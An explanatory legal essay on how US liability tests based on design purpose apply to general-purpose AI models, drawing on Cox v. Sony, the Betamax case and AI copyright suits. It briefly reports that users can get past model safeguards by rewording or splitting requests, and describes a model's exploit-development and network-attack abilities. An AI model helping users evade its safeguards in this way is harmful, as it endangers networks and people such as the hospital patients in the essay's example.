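# Why Liability Tests Based on Design Purpose Struggle with General-Purpose AI Models

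## What do design-purpose tests ask, and what is a general-purpose model?

A design-purpose test makes a toolmaker's liability for its users' actions depend on what the toolmaker made, adapted or promoted the tool to do. In the United States, judges have applied such tests to video recorders and file-sharing software, and Congress has written them into laws on hidden microphones and on devices that defeat copy protection. Engineers chose the main function of each of these products before building it, so a court could infer its purpose from the product itself, the advertising and the company's documents. These tests are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which is an AI model trained on broad data that can perform many tasks its developer did not individually specify, from summarising a lease to repairing a computer program. Some of these tasks are harmful, and the developer may not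 have chosen any of those.

### Liability for someone else's wrong

Liability is direct when the defendant committed the wrong. A man who copies a film without permission and sells the discs is directly liable to the film's owner.

Secondary liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed directly. It matters most where the direct wrongdoers are numerous, poor or impossible to find. The record companies in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) could have sued the people sharing their songs online, as copyright owners sometimes do, but there were so many that such suits changed little. The companies sued the internet provider instead.

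Contributory liability, one of two kinds of secondary liability in copyright law, falls on a person who intentionally contributes to another's infringement. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), gives the example of an advertising agency that knowingly advertised infringing works. The agency could be liable without copying anything because it helped sell the copies. Lower courts used to treat knowledge and a material contribution as enough in such cases. Since *Cox*, a plaintiff must prove that the provider intended its service to be used for infringement.

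Vicarious liability requires no intent. A person is liable if they profit directly from an infringement and have the right and ability to stop it but don't, even if they didn't know about that particular infringement. For example, if a band plays songs without a licence, a venue owner who takes a share of the ticket money and could have stopped the show may have to pay the songwriters.

Design-purpose tests apply mainly to contributory liability. A manufacturer that sells to many strangers is seldom present when a buyer misuses its product, and it rarely puts in writing that it hoped for the misuse. Judges have therefore inferred the manufacturer's intent from how it promoted the product and what other uses the product has.

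### The three tests

Under the inducement test, a maker is liable if it actively encouraged users to commit the wrong, as shown by affirmative words or acts. The rule comes from patent law, where the U.S. Code's section on *Infringement of patent* makes whoever "actively induces infringement of a patent" liable as an infringer. The Supreme Court has recognised the same rule in copyright. File-sharing companies that marketed their software as a way to get copyrighted music are the standard example.

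Under the substantial non-infringing use test, a court may not infer unlawful intent from the sale of a product alone if the product has a real lawful use. This test too began in patent law. The U.S. Code makes the seller of a component liable if he knows it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing a patent, but exempts staple articles of commerce, which are ordinary goods with substantial non-infringing uses. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, the Supreme Court borrowed the exemption for copyright in 1984, in a case about video recorders. Buyers could lawfully record a broadcast to watch later, so selling the machines was not contributory infringement even though some buyers would copy films for sale. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court stated that a service is "tailored to infringement" if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

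A primary-purpose test covers a product that its maker primarily designed for a forbidden use, or that is primarily useful for one. These tests come from individual statutes, each with its own wording. For example, the chapter of copyright law that the U.S. Copyright Office publishes as *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* bans trafficking in technology "primarily designed or produced" to circumvent copy protection. It also bans trafficking in technology that has only limited commercially significant uses besides circumvention, or that the seller knowingly markets for circumvention. These two additional grounds closely resemble the other two tests.

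Federal wiretapping law uses a slightly different test. The U.S. Code's section on *Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising* of interception devices makes it an offence to ship a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual page, *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, lists the devices Congress had in mind in 1968: a transmitter in a martini olive, and microphones disguised as wristwatches, fountain pens or cigarette packs. The legislative history exempts the directional microphones that broadcasters ordinarily use at sports events. Such a microphone could presumably pick up a private conversation across a park, but eavesdropping is not its main use, whereas the olive transmitter has no other obvious use.

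### How a developer makes a general-purpose model

An engineer who builds a microphone decides what it will do and then works out how to make it do so. The developer of a general-purpose model makes such decisions at only some steps of development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, trace a similar sequence for copyright law and find that choices throughout it have legal consequences.

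The developer first collects an immense number of examples from across the internet. Its staff and contractors clean the data, delete duplicates and often filter out harmful material, sometimes including dangerous knowledge. Filtering is a decision about function, because the developer is choosing what the model should not be able to do, but it is imprecise. If a developer removes every manual on breaking into computers, the model may still learn much of what an intruder needs from ordinary programming books.

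The next stage is pretraining. A neural network, the kind of program that underlies these models, consists of layers of connected units, and a "weight" is a number that sets the strength of one connection. A language model is usually trained to predict the next piece of text. When it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This process covers billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model acquires whatever internal patterns help with this task, without anyone writing rules for translating Portuguese or spotting an error in a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts these automatically discovered patterns with hand-coded ones.

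Developers have the least control over a model's particular functions during pretraining. They choose the model's size, data and computing budget, so they know roughly how capable it will be overall. They do not specify which abilities it will have, and new ones sometimes appear unpredictably, though researchers dispute how surprising these are.

Further training, or post-training, is much more deliberate. A developer that wants a model to be good at radiology may train it on a large set of radiological images. The developer may also reward answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem or a program that runs correctly. A company that rewards its model for working code has chosen coding as a function about as plainly as any manufacturer chooses one, but it has not chosen, at least not one by one, everything else that comes with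 skill at coding.

Developers choose safeguards to restrict what users can get a model to do. They filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, limit who gets access, and train models to refuse certain requests. The model may well still have the underlying ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on safeguards have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

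Before release, the developer usually builds the model into a larger system, and in doing so chooses functions again. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. Additional code can let a model plan, operate a computer and pursue a goal over many steps. A developer that connects its model to the internet and a command line has decided to let it act on other people's machines as well as write about them.

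Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface, which lets it watch for misuse, change the safeguards and close accounts. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot then recall them, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and can run the model where nobody is monitoring. Lee and colleagues point out that someone other than the company that did the initial training may do the fine-tuning, a common form of further training, so the firm that chose a particular function may not be the one that created the general ability behind it.

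### A coding model and a hospital

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and then gives it extensive further training in writing and repairing software. The company advertises it to programmers, and most of its users are programmers. The model turns out to be able to break into computer networks as well. Someone with no connection to the company uses the model to get into a hospital's network and shut down its systems, harming patients. The attacker is directly liable, though he may never be found, and the question is whether the company is liable too.

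*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a new general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do so. According to the paper, the ability resulted from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

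Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in controlled evaluations that the same model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers gave it network access and directed it to attack. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

What the company in the hospital case had in mind could vary a good deal, and four versions are worth keeping apart.

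1. The company aimed at the capability. It rewarded the model for breaking into practice networks, perhaps because it hoped to sell the model to security firms.
2. The company foresaw the capability before training. One of its researchers warned that a much better programmer would also be a much better intruder, and management went ahead because it wanted the programmer.
3. The company discovered the capability before release. Nobody had predicted it, but testers watched the model break into a practice network some weeks before the launch.
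4. The company never knew. It learned what its model could do when the hospital's systems went down.

In the last three versions the capability is unintended, meaning that the developer did not aim for it. That label covers a wide range of conduct. A company that foresaw the danger had time to change the data or the training, and one that discovered it late could still delay the launch, add safeguards or restrict access. A company that never knew may have tested carefully and missed something, or it may have hardly tested at all.

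The versions can also overlap, since a company may foresee an ability and later confirm it. Anthropic's model fits at least the third version. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at developing exploits worried them in internal testing and was a primary reason for a limited rollout instead of a general release. Anthropic did not train the model for this skill, but people there may still have expected it.

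All four versions concern what the company wanted or knew about the model. The company doesn't know about the stranger or his plan in any of them, and a company that intends to build a tool that can break into networks doesn't necessarily intend for somebody to attack a hospital with it.

The first two tests are also hard to apply here because they concern infringement. The stranger broke into a network and hurt people, and no one is suing over a patent or copyright he infringed. The inducement and substantial non-infringing use tests therefore apply only by analogy, with "unlawful intrusion" read for "infringement" and "lawful" for "non-infringing". The analogy has some support. The copyright rules were themselves borrowed from patent law, and Justice Sotomayor, concurring in the judgment in *Cox*, quoted the 1984 decision for the point that secondary liability exists in "virtually all areas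 of the law". But the majority's reasoning in *Cox* was specific to copyright. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another's infringement, and the Supreme Court was unwilling to go beyond the forms of liability it had already recognised. A judge hearing the hospital's claim would not be bound by that reasoning, and might find it persuasive or might start from the ordinary law of negligence.

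## What must be proved today to hold a toolmaker liable for its users?

To hold a toolmaker contributorily liable under American copyright law, a copyright owner must now prove that the toolmaker intended its users' infringement. The owner can prove intent only by showing that the toolmaker induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Cox* on 25 March 2026. Plaintiffs who sued AI companies over users' infringement had mostly relied on an older theory, accepted by lower courts for half a century, that a company is liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

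### The older rule

Courts held people liable for contributing to copyright infringement long before software existed. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Ochoa (2026) discusses *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers*, a 1911 Supreme Court case. Kalem hired a writer to read the novel *Ben-Hur* and describe scenes from it, then filmed actors performing those scenes. It sold the films to wholesalers, and theatre owners showed them to paying audiences.

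The courts treated the public showings as the infringement, which made the theatre owners the direct infringers. Kalem argued that it had only sold films, and that buyers could use them innocently by showing them in private. The appeals court replied that these innocent uses only meant the publisher had to prove that Kalem was promoting the infringing use, which Kalem's advertisements to theatre owners did prove. The Supreme Court agreed and added that Kalem had made the films especially for public showing.

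In the same passage, the Supreme Court mentioned a harder case that it did not have to decide, in which a merchant sells liquor while suspecting, or even knowing, that the buyer plans to do something unlawful with it. Earlier courts had held that "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" did not make the merchant responsible. The justices said that such sales could raise subtle questions about when a seller becomes an accomplice, but that Kalem's conduct raised none.

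The federal appeals court in New York stated the modern rule in *Gershwin Publishing Corp. v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971), holding that a person who, "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes" to it could be liable. Because of the "or", a defendant who knew of the infringement and gave real help could be liable without encouraging or wanting it. According to Ochoa, every federal appeals court that considered this standard adopted it.

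*A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) shows how the rule worked for software. Napster kept a central index of the music files on its users' computers, but the files themselves went directly from one user's computer to another's. The appeals court for the western states held that Napster could be liable if it learned of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available through its system, and failed to act. Napster shut down because it could not comply with the resulting injunction. In a 2007 case against Amazon, the same court stated the test more generally, holding that an operator was liable if it actually knew of specific infringing material, could take "simple measures" against it, and continued to provide access.

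Under these decisions, a company's liability depended largely on how it responded to notices of infringement, so copyright owners had good reason to send many of them.

### How Cox lost and then won

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software traced illegally shared songs to particular internet connections. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Each notice identified a subscriber's account but couldn't identify the person responsible, who might be anyone in a household or a coffee shop.

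Cox responded to infringement notices in stages. It sent a warning after the second notice about an account, then cut off access until the subscriber responded, then suspended service until the subscriber telephoned for another warning. After 13 notices, it would consider ending service. It ended service for only 32 subscribers over infringement in the period, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited messages in which Cox employees showed little wish to lose paying customers over piracy. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement MarkMonitor identified.

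A jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld the contributory claim because, in the court's view, the evidence showed more than bare knowledge: Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular accounts, believed it would continue, and kept serving those accounts for the revenue.

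The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed only the contributory claim, and all nine justices agreed that Cox should win. Because the Copyright Act does not expressly impose secondary liability, Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, limited it to the two grounds he found in the Court's precedents: inducement, from the 2005 *Grokster* case about file-sharing software, and tailoring, from the 1984 case about video recorders.

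Justice Thomas then ruled out knowledge as a substitute for inducing infringement or tailoring a service to it. He cited *Kalem* on the indifferent seller, the video-recorder case on sellers who should know that some customers may infringe, and *Grokster* for the point that failing to prevent infringement is not enough alone. Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe and had discouraged it with warnings and suspensions. Internet access also has many lawful uses. The Fourth Circuit had therefore created a new form of liability when it held that supplying a known infringer was enough.

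The majority's use of *Kalem* is open to question. The justices in 1911 were reporting what other courts had held about liquor, and they then said that the case before them was different. Justice Thomas cited the remark as though it had settled the matter for copyright. In one respect, the remark fits *Cox* better than the video-recorder case does, because a liquor merchant may know what a particular buyer is planning, whereas the recorder's maker knew only that some unidentified customers might infringe. But the merchant makes a single sale, while Cox kept supplying the same accounts every month.

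### One sale or a continuing service

Ochoa thinks the main thing the majority overlooked was the difference between selling a product and providing a service. A manufacturer has nothing more to do with the buyer after selling a video recorder, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may later learn something it could not have known when they signed up. The question in *Cox* was whether the provider must then stop serving them, and the majority answered it with precedents about products without discussing the difference.

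Two other law professors, Christopher Cotropia and James Gibson, think the difference matters less than it seems to. Sprigman (2026) explains their argument in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*. The important question is whether a provider can stop the infringing uses without also stopping the lawful ones. The maker of the video recorder could not stop infringement without withdrawing the machine from sale, whereas YouTube can look at a video named in a notice and take it down. Cox is closer to the recorder's maker, because the transmission is over by the time a notice arrives and Cox cannot check whether it infringed anything. Its one effective remedy is to cut off the connection, which also stops everything lawful that the household does online.

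Sprigman finds this persuasive but points out that Cotropia and Gibson had to supply the reasoning, since the majority gave very little. Lower courts may adopt their principle, but *Cox* does not require them to.

If courts did adopt it, how a developer releases a general-purpose model would matter a great deal. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot recall them, so it is much like the seller of a video recorder. A company that hosts the model can refuse individual requests, which makes it more like YouTube, but its task is harder. YouTube can compare a video with the film it supposedly copies, whereas a request for help breaking into a hospital's network may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a consultant the hospital has hired to test its defences.

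On a literal reading of *Cox*, none of this affects contributory liability. A developer that hosts its model and ignores what it sees has still not induced infringement, and its service still has lawful uses. The majority mentioned only a "service" when it defined tailoring, so a defendant might argue that the test does not cover downloadable weights. Sprigman sees no obvious reason to exclude products, and the test came from a case about a product.

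### The concurring justices' objections

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that there are only two ways to prove intent. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court had said its video-recorder decision was never meant to shut out "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law". The majority did not mention that passage. Justice Sotomayor instead asked whether Cox had aided and abetted its subscribers, and concluded that it had not.

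Her argument fits the precedents better. Each of the two earlier decisions recognised a ground for liability, and neither ruled out others. Ochoa adds that the majority took its definition of tailoring from a concurring opinion in *Grokster* that only three justices had signed. That opinion did not contain the word "tailored", and it did not present its two grounds as the only ones.

Justice Sotomayor also objected that the majority's rule removes an incentive created by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act gave internet providers a safe harbour from certain copyright claims if they reasonably carried out a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. (Cox could not use it here because an earlier decision had ruled it out for the period in question.) This gave providers a reason to act against piracy, which disappears if a provider that does nothing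 is not liable anyway. Justice Sotomayor imagined a customer who tells a shop he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without becoming liable for his piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer do "anything at all".

Justice Thomas replied that the 1998 Act created defences and did not impose liability. He also cited a clause under which failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against a provider's argument that its conduct was not infringing. This is a fair reading of the text, but it does not explain why Congress would have protected access providers from a claim that nobody could win.

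The safe harbour is still useful to websites that store their users' files. Ochoa expects them to keep removing material when they receive a notice, because copyright owners can still sue them for direct and vicarious infringement, neither of which requires intent.

The older theory also survives in trademark law for now. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa observes that the majority in *Cox* disapproved of almost exactly this standard without mentioning the 1982 decision. He expects trademark defendants to challenge the rule. Until one succeeds, a judge looking for an analogy in the hospital case could find Supreme Court authority on either side.

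### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and other newspapers brought similar suits. They claimed that the companies infringed directly by copying the newspapers' articles to train language models. They also claimed contributory infringement, arguing that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced long passages of those articles, so its users were infringing and the companies were helping them.

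Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the contributory claim on 26 March 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit*, 2025) and gave his reasons in April. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp*, shows how closely he followed the older theory. For material contribution, he relied on widely publicised instances of infringement and more than 100 pages of examples attached to the complaints. For knowledge, he relied on published reports and the Times's warning to the companies before it sued.

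OpenAI and Microsoft argued that their products had substantial non-infringing uses, as the video recorder did. Judge Stein gave four reasons why the cases they cited did not settle the matter:

1. Courts had decided those cases on the evidence, at summary judgment or after a trial, whereas he was only deciding whether the complaints could go forward.
2. Those cases concerned inducement, and the newspapers were alleging material contribution.
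3. The defendants in those cases had no ongoing relationship with the people who used their products.
4. Those defendants had not built their products out of the works they were accused of taking.

*Cox* removed the basis for the second reason by rejecting material contribution as a separate theory. It also badly weakened the third, since Cox had an ongoing relationship with all its subscribers and still won. The first was only ever a reason to wait for evidence. The fourth is the most specific to AI, and the Supreme Court did not need to consider it because internet providers don't use copyrighted songs to build their networks. Still, training a model on newspaper articles bears more directly on whether the company itself infringed than on whether it wanted its users to infringe.

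After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the ground that the Times could not show intent. *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, reports that the newspaper dropped the claim and sought permission to bring a different one against Microsoft. The new claim was that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it specifically to train OpenAI's models. In this version, the direct infringer was OpenAI instead of ChatGPT's users, and the tool was a platform made for one customer. Both changes brought the claim closer to what *Cox* requires.

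In August, Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News amend their complaints, holding that they had not shown good cause, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* records. He also dismissed their "material contribution" claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, which were based on infringement by end users. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring those claims again. It did not cover the claims that the companies themselves infringed by copying articles.

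The publisher Ziff Davis got a slightly different result. Judge Stein dismissed its active contributory claim with prejudice. He had earlier paused its claims about certain newer models, including o1 and GPT-5, and he dismissed those without prejudice. Ziff Davis may therefore be able to refile claims about those models, though it would need evidence of intent that it has not yet offered. The music publisher Concord had already dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic in another case.

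Because the newspapers dropped the claim, Judge Stein denied OpenAI's motion as moot and did not decide whether ChatGPT satisfies either part of the *Cox* test. The Times had many examples of infringing outputs and had warned OpenAI directly, which was about as much evidence of knowledge as a plaintiff could hope to have before trial, but it evidently did not think this would prove intent. Similarly, a hospital that showed an AI company had received repeated warnings about intruders using its model would have proved only that the company knew about them.

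### Ignored notices

One early ruling points the other way. The photographer Michael Grecco's company sued Twitter, now called X, alleging that users had posted 111 of his photographs without permission and that Twitter had done nothing about his takedown notices. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a federal trial judge in California allowed the contributory claim to proceed. She found no inducement, because failing to remove a photograph did not show an aim of promoting infringement, and she did not find that Twitter's service was tailored to infringement. She instead applied the older test, and the claim survived because Twitter allegedly knew of the infringement and had a simple measure available to address it.

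The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Grecco had identified specific infringing material, Twitter had taken no action, and Grecco alleged that Twitter's infringement was wilful. *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, sharply criticises this reasoning. Cox had also received a huge number of notices, and the judge did not explain what made Twitter's inaction wilful beyond repeating Grecco's allegation. The post suggests that she had written most of her opinion before *Cox* came out and did not want to start again.

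The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reads the ruling more sympathetically, on the ground that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored concrete notices altogether. But Justice Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings and suspensions to show that Cox had not induced anyone, and he also wrote that knowledge plus "insufficient action to prevent" infringement cannot create contributory liability. It is hard to see how doing nothing could amount to encouragement if doing too little does not. A better argument for *Grecco* would be that Twitter, unlike Cox, could look at each photograph and remove it without cutting anybody off. The judge may have had this in mind, but she did not say so.

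She also allowed a direct infringement claim, on the theory that Twitter itself displayed the photographs once it refused to remove them. That theory would avoid *Cox*, since direct infringement requires no intent. In June 2026, another California federal court rejected a similar argument against YouTube, according to Eric Goldman's blog. The same month, X Corp. (2026) asked a different federal judge to dismiss a copyright suit against it, arguing that *Cox* had rejected material contribution.

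A host that ignores notices can still be held vicariously liable. DISH Network, a television company, had won a $42 million default judgment against a Ukrainian hosting firm that advertised its servers as "DMCA Ignored" and allegedly disregarded more than 500 notices. In November 2026 a judge in Seattle refused to set the judgment aside. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that she found *Cox* had not changed vicarious liability, which was enough to support the judgment regardless of any change to contributory liability.

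No federal appeals court is known to have endorsed *Grecco* by early December 2026. The most obvious opportunity was a case against Grande Communications, another internet provider, which a federal appeals court had decided under the older theory in 2024. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated that decision in *Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated* (2026) and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*. But according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away*, the record companies told the appeals court in July that they would not pursue the merits further, and the two sides were still arguing over who should pay the costs, including about $4 million in bond premiums.

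## Can a tool with countless lawful uses fail the substantial non-infringing use test?

A general-purpose model will almost always pass the substantial non-infringing use test if a court judges the model as a whole. It has so many lawful uses that even a great deal of harmful use is a tiny share of the total. Since *Cox*, failing this test has been one of only two ways to show that a provider intended its users' infringement, so plaintiffs have good reason to ask courts to judge only part of the product. In May 2026, three authors suing the chipmaker NVIDIA persuaded a judge to do that, at least at an early stage of the case.

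### Ink for a mimeograph

The test comes from disputes over ordinary supplies for patented machines. The A.B. Dick Company sold a patented mimeograph, an office duplicating machine, on condition that buyers use it only with the company's stencils and ink. Sidney Henry, a dealer who knew about the condition, sold a can of ink to a woman who owned one of the machines, expecting her to break the condition. In *Henry v. A.B. Dick Co.* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held Henry liable for contributing to patent infringement.

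The justices did not want to make every ink dealer liable. They wrote that selling an article with both infringing and lawful uses was not enough, because such a rule "would block the wheels of commerce". The seller also had to intend the infringing use, which a court could presume if the article had no other use. Ink has many other uses, so Henry's liability rested on what he knew about one particular buyer and what he expected that buyer to do.

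The Supreme Court overruled the decision five years later on a different point but left the remark about dual uses intact. Congress put the idea into the Patent Act in 1952 as the exemption for staple articles of commerce. Patent courts read the exemption generously, so a seller is not liable for the sale alone unless the item is almost uniquely suited to the patented invention.

### The Betamax case

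In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, Justice Stevens (1984) extended this rule to copyright. Sony made and sold millions of Betamax home video recorders. Universal and Disney sued in 1976 because owners were taping their films and programmes from television. They sought damages and profits from Sony, and an order to stop it making and selling the machine, but asked for nothing from the owners. Sony won at trial and lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court heard argument twice before ruling for Sony by five votes to four.

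Both sides surveyed Betamax owners in 1978. Both surveys showed that most owners mainly used the machine for time-shifting, which means recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it, and that a substantial number were building libraries of tapes. In Sony's survey, 7.3% of all use was recording sport, and representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to the recording.

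The majority found time-shifting lawful for two reasons. First, many copyright owners were happy to allow it, and Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of television programming. Second, even without permission, time-shifting at home was fair use, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them. The machine's main use was therefore lawful, and Justice Stevens saw no need to "give precise content" to how much lawful use is commercially significant.

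He adopted the rule because a copyright owner who can stop the sale of a machine, or demand a royalty on each one, effectively controls a technology that copyright does not cover. Without it, Universal and Disney would have gained some control over how viewers recorded everyone else's programmes, including those of broadcasters who welcomed the larger audience.

Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the makers of typewriters, cameras and photocopiers should not be liable for every misuse. But he would have based liability on how people actually used the machine. The maker would not be liable if a significant portion of the use was lawful, but could be if virtually all of it infringed. The trial judge had declined to work out the proportion, so Justice Blackmun would have sent the case back. He also accused the majority of confusing liability with remedy. A court could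 order a royalty instead of a ban, or Sony might be able to add what a developer today would call a safeguard, a circuit that let broadcasters jam the taping of particular programmes.

The worry about control doesn't apply well to the hospital whose network a stranger attacked with a general-purpose model. The hospital has no monopoly to extend. If it won, it would receive compensation for its losses but no power to license the model or decide who else may use it. The older worry about obstructing commerce does apply, since a developer facing very large damages might restrict a product that millions of people use lawfully. But every form of product liability raises that worry, and courts do not usually respond by excusing every product with a lawful use.

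### How much lawful use is substantial?

Justice Stevens gave two versions of the rule in consecutive sentences. The first protects a maker if people "widely" use the product for legitimate purposes. The second requires only that the product be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Because the first version depends on actual use, a product that is capable of lawful use but mostly attracts infringers passes only the second.

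*In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003) concerned a service that let people swap music through instant messaging and encrypted the traffic so that its operator could not see what they were swapping. Judge Richard Posner could imagine lawful uses for Aimster, but the company had produced no evidence that anyone had ever used it lawfully. He also held that the provider of a service with lawful uses could still be liable if the infringing uses were substantial, unless it showed that eliminating or greatly reducing those infringing uses would have been "disproportionately costly".

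For a general-purpose model, Judge Posner's approach would matter more than the percentage of uses that are lawful. Having millions of lawful users would not be a sufficient defense, and the developer would have to explain why it had not filtered out the unlawful ones. After *Cox*, though, a court could hardly apply this approach in copyright cases, because failing to prevent infringement is not enough for liability.

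Two years after *Aimster*, the Supreme Court left the meaning of "substantial" unsettled in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Court, decided the case on inducement and so did not need to revisit the Betamax rule. Six justices discussed the rule anyway and split three to three.

The film and music companies' own expert estimated that 75% of the files available on Grokster were infringing and another 15% probably were. Justice Breyer (2005) noted that the remaining 10% or so was close to the roughly 9% of authorised time-shifting in the Betamax case, and concluded that Grokster's software passed the test. He thought the rule should be easy to satisfy, because people often discover a new technology's lawful uses only after they have had it for a while.

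Justice Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy, thought the evidence of lawful use was thin and largely anecdotal. Grokster's users might well have made many lawful copies, but she did not think a large number was enough, because they shared so many files that the infringing copies could still far outnumber the lawful ones.

Justice Ginsburg had the stronger argument about the figures. The 9% in the Betamax case covered only the taping that copyright owners had authorised. The majority in that case also held that unauthorised time-shifting at home was fair use, so most of what Betamax owners did was lawful. Nobody had made a similar finding about Grokster's users.

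The *Cox* majority took its definition of tailoring from Justice Ginsburg's opinion but did not say whether it also adopted her stricter view of the evidence, so a court could still rule either way on a product with 10% lawful use. General-purpose models have a far larger share of lawful use than that.

### Why generality defeats the test

Suppose people use a narrow hacking tool 10,000 times in a year, and 9,000 of those uses are harmful. In the same year, they use a general-purpose model a billion times, and 90,000 of those uses are harmful. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each harmful use does the same damage.

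| Product | Total uses | Harmful uses | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| General-purpose model | 1,000,000,000 | 90,000 | 0.009% |
| Both sold as one product | 1,000,010,000 | 99,000 | 0.0099% |

Ten percent of the narrow tool's uses are lawful, about the same share as Grokster's, so the tool might fail under Justice Ginsburg's approach and would probably pass under Justice Breyer's. The model's users do ten times as much harm, yet the model passes under anyone's approach. Its users would have to commit 900 million harmful acts a year before the harmful share of its uses matched the tool's.

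The last row shows a more serious problem with the test. If the model's developer buys the narrow tool and builds it into the model, every harmful use continues, but the tool's 9,000 become a very small fraction of all uses. A company can therefore improve its legal position by adding lawful functions, without preventing any attacks.

The harmful share of uses is useful to a court when a plaintiff wants the model taken off the market, because everyone else would lose the other 999,910,000 uses. Universal and Disney were asking for that kind of order. But if a hospital wants compensation for its losses, the number of people who used the same model to summarise a lease has little bearing on its claim. Counting uses also gives each of them equal weight. That is tolerable in copyright, where one copied song is much like another, but shutting down a hospital has far greater consequences than an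 ordinary day's use of a chatbot.

Some plaintiffs have claimed that a model has no lawful uses. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that every output of Meta's LLaMA models was an infringing adaptation of their books. If they were right, the harmful share would be 100%. The judge dismissed that claim in November 2023 because the authors had not described any outputs, let alone one that adapted a book. Artists suing the image-generation company Stability AI made a similar argument, and their judge was sceptical, partly because they had admitted that the outputs were unlikely to look like the training images. This argument would not help the hospital, because lawful outputs such as lease summaries are clearly not intrusions.

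### NVIDIA's scripts

The other way to get past a tool's many lawful uses is to change which uses the court counts. Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan sued NVIDIA for training its language models on copies of their books. They also brought a contributory infringement claim over NeMo Megatron, a software toolkit NVIDIA's customers use to build their own models. They alleged that the toolkit came with scripts (short automated programs) for downloading a dataset called The Pile and preparing it for training. The Pile included about 196,640 books, which the plaintiffs said came from a pirate site.

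NVIDIA (2026) answered that the product was the whole toolkit, which it compared to Cox's internet service. Customers could use the toolkit to train models on licensed or public-domain text, recognise speech or analyse biological molecules. The download function was optional, and customers had to modify a script to use it. NVIDIA added that the authors suing it had not named any customer who had used the toolkit to get The Pile. It warned that, under the authors' theory, suppliers of cloud platforms and compilers could be liable for whatever their customers did.

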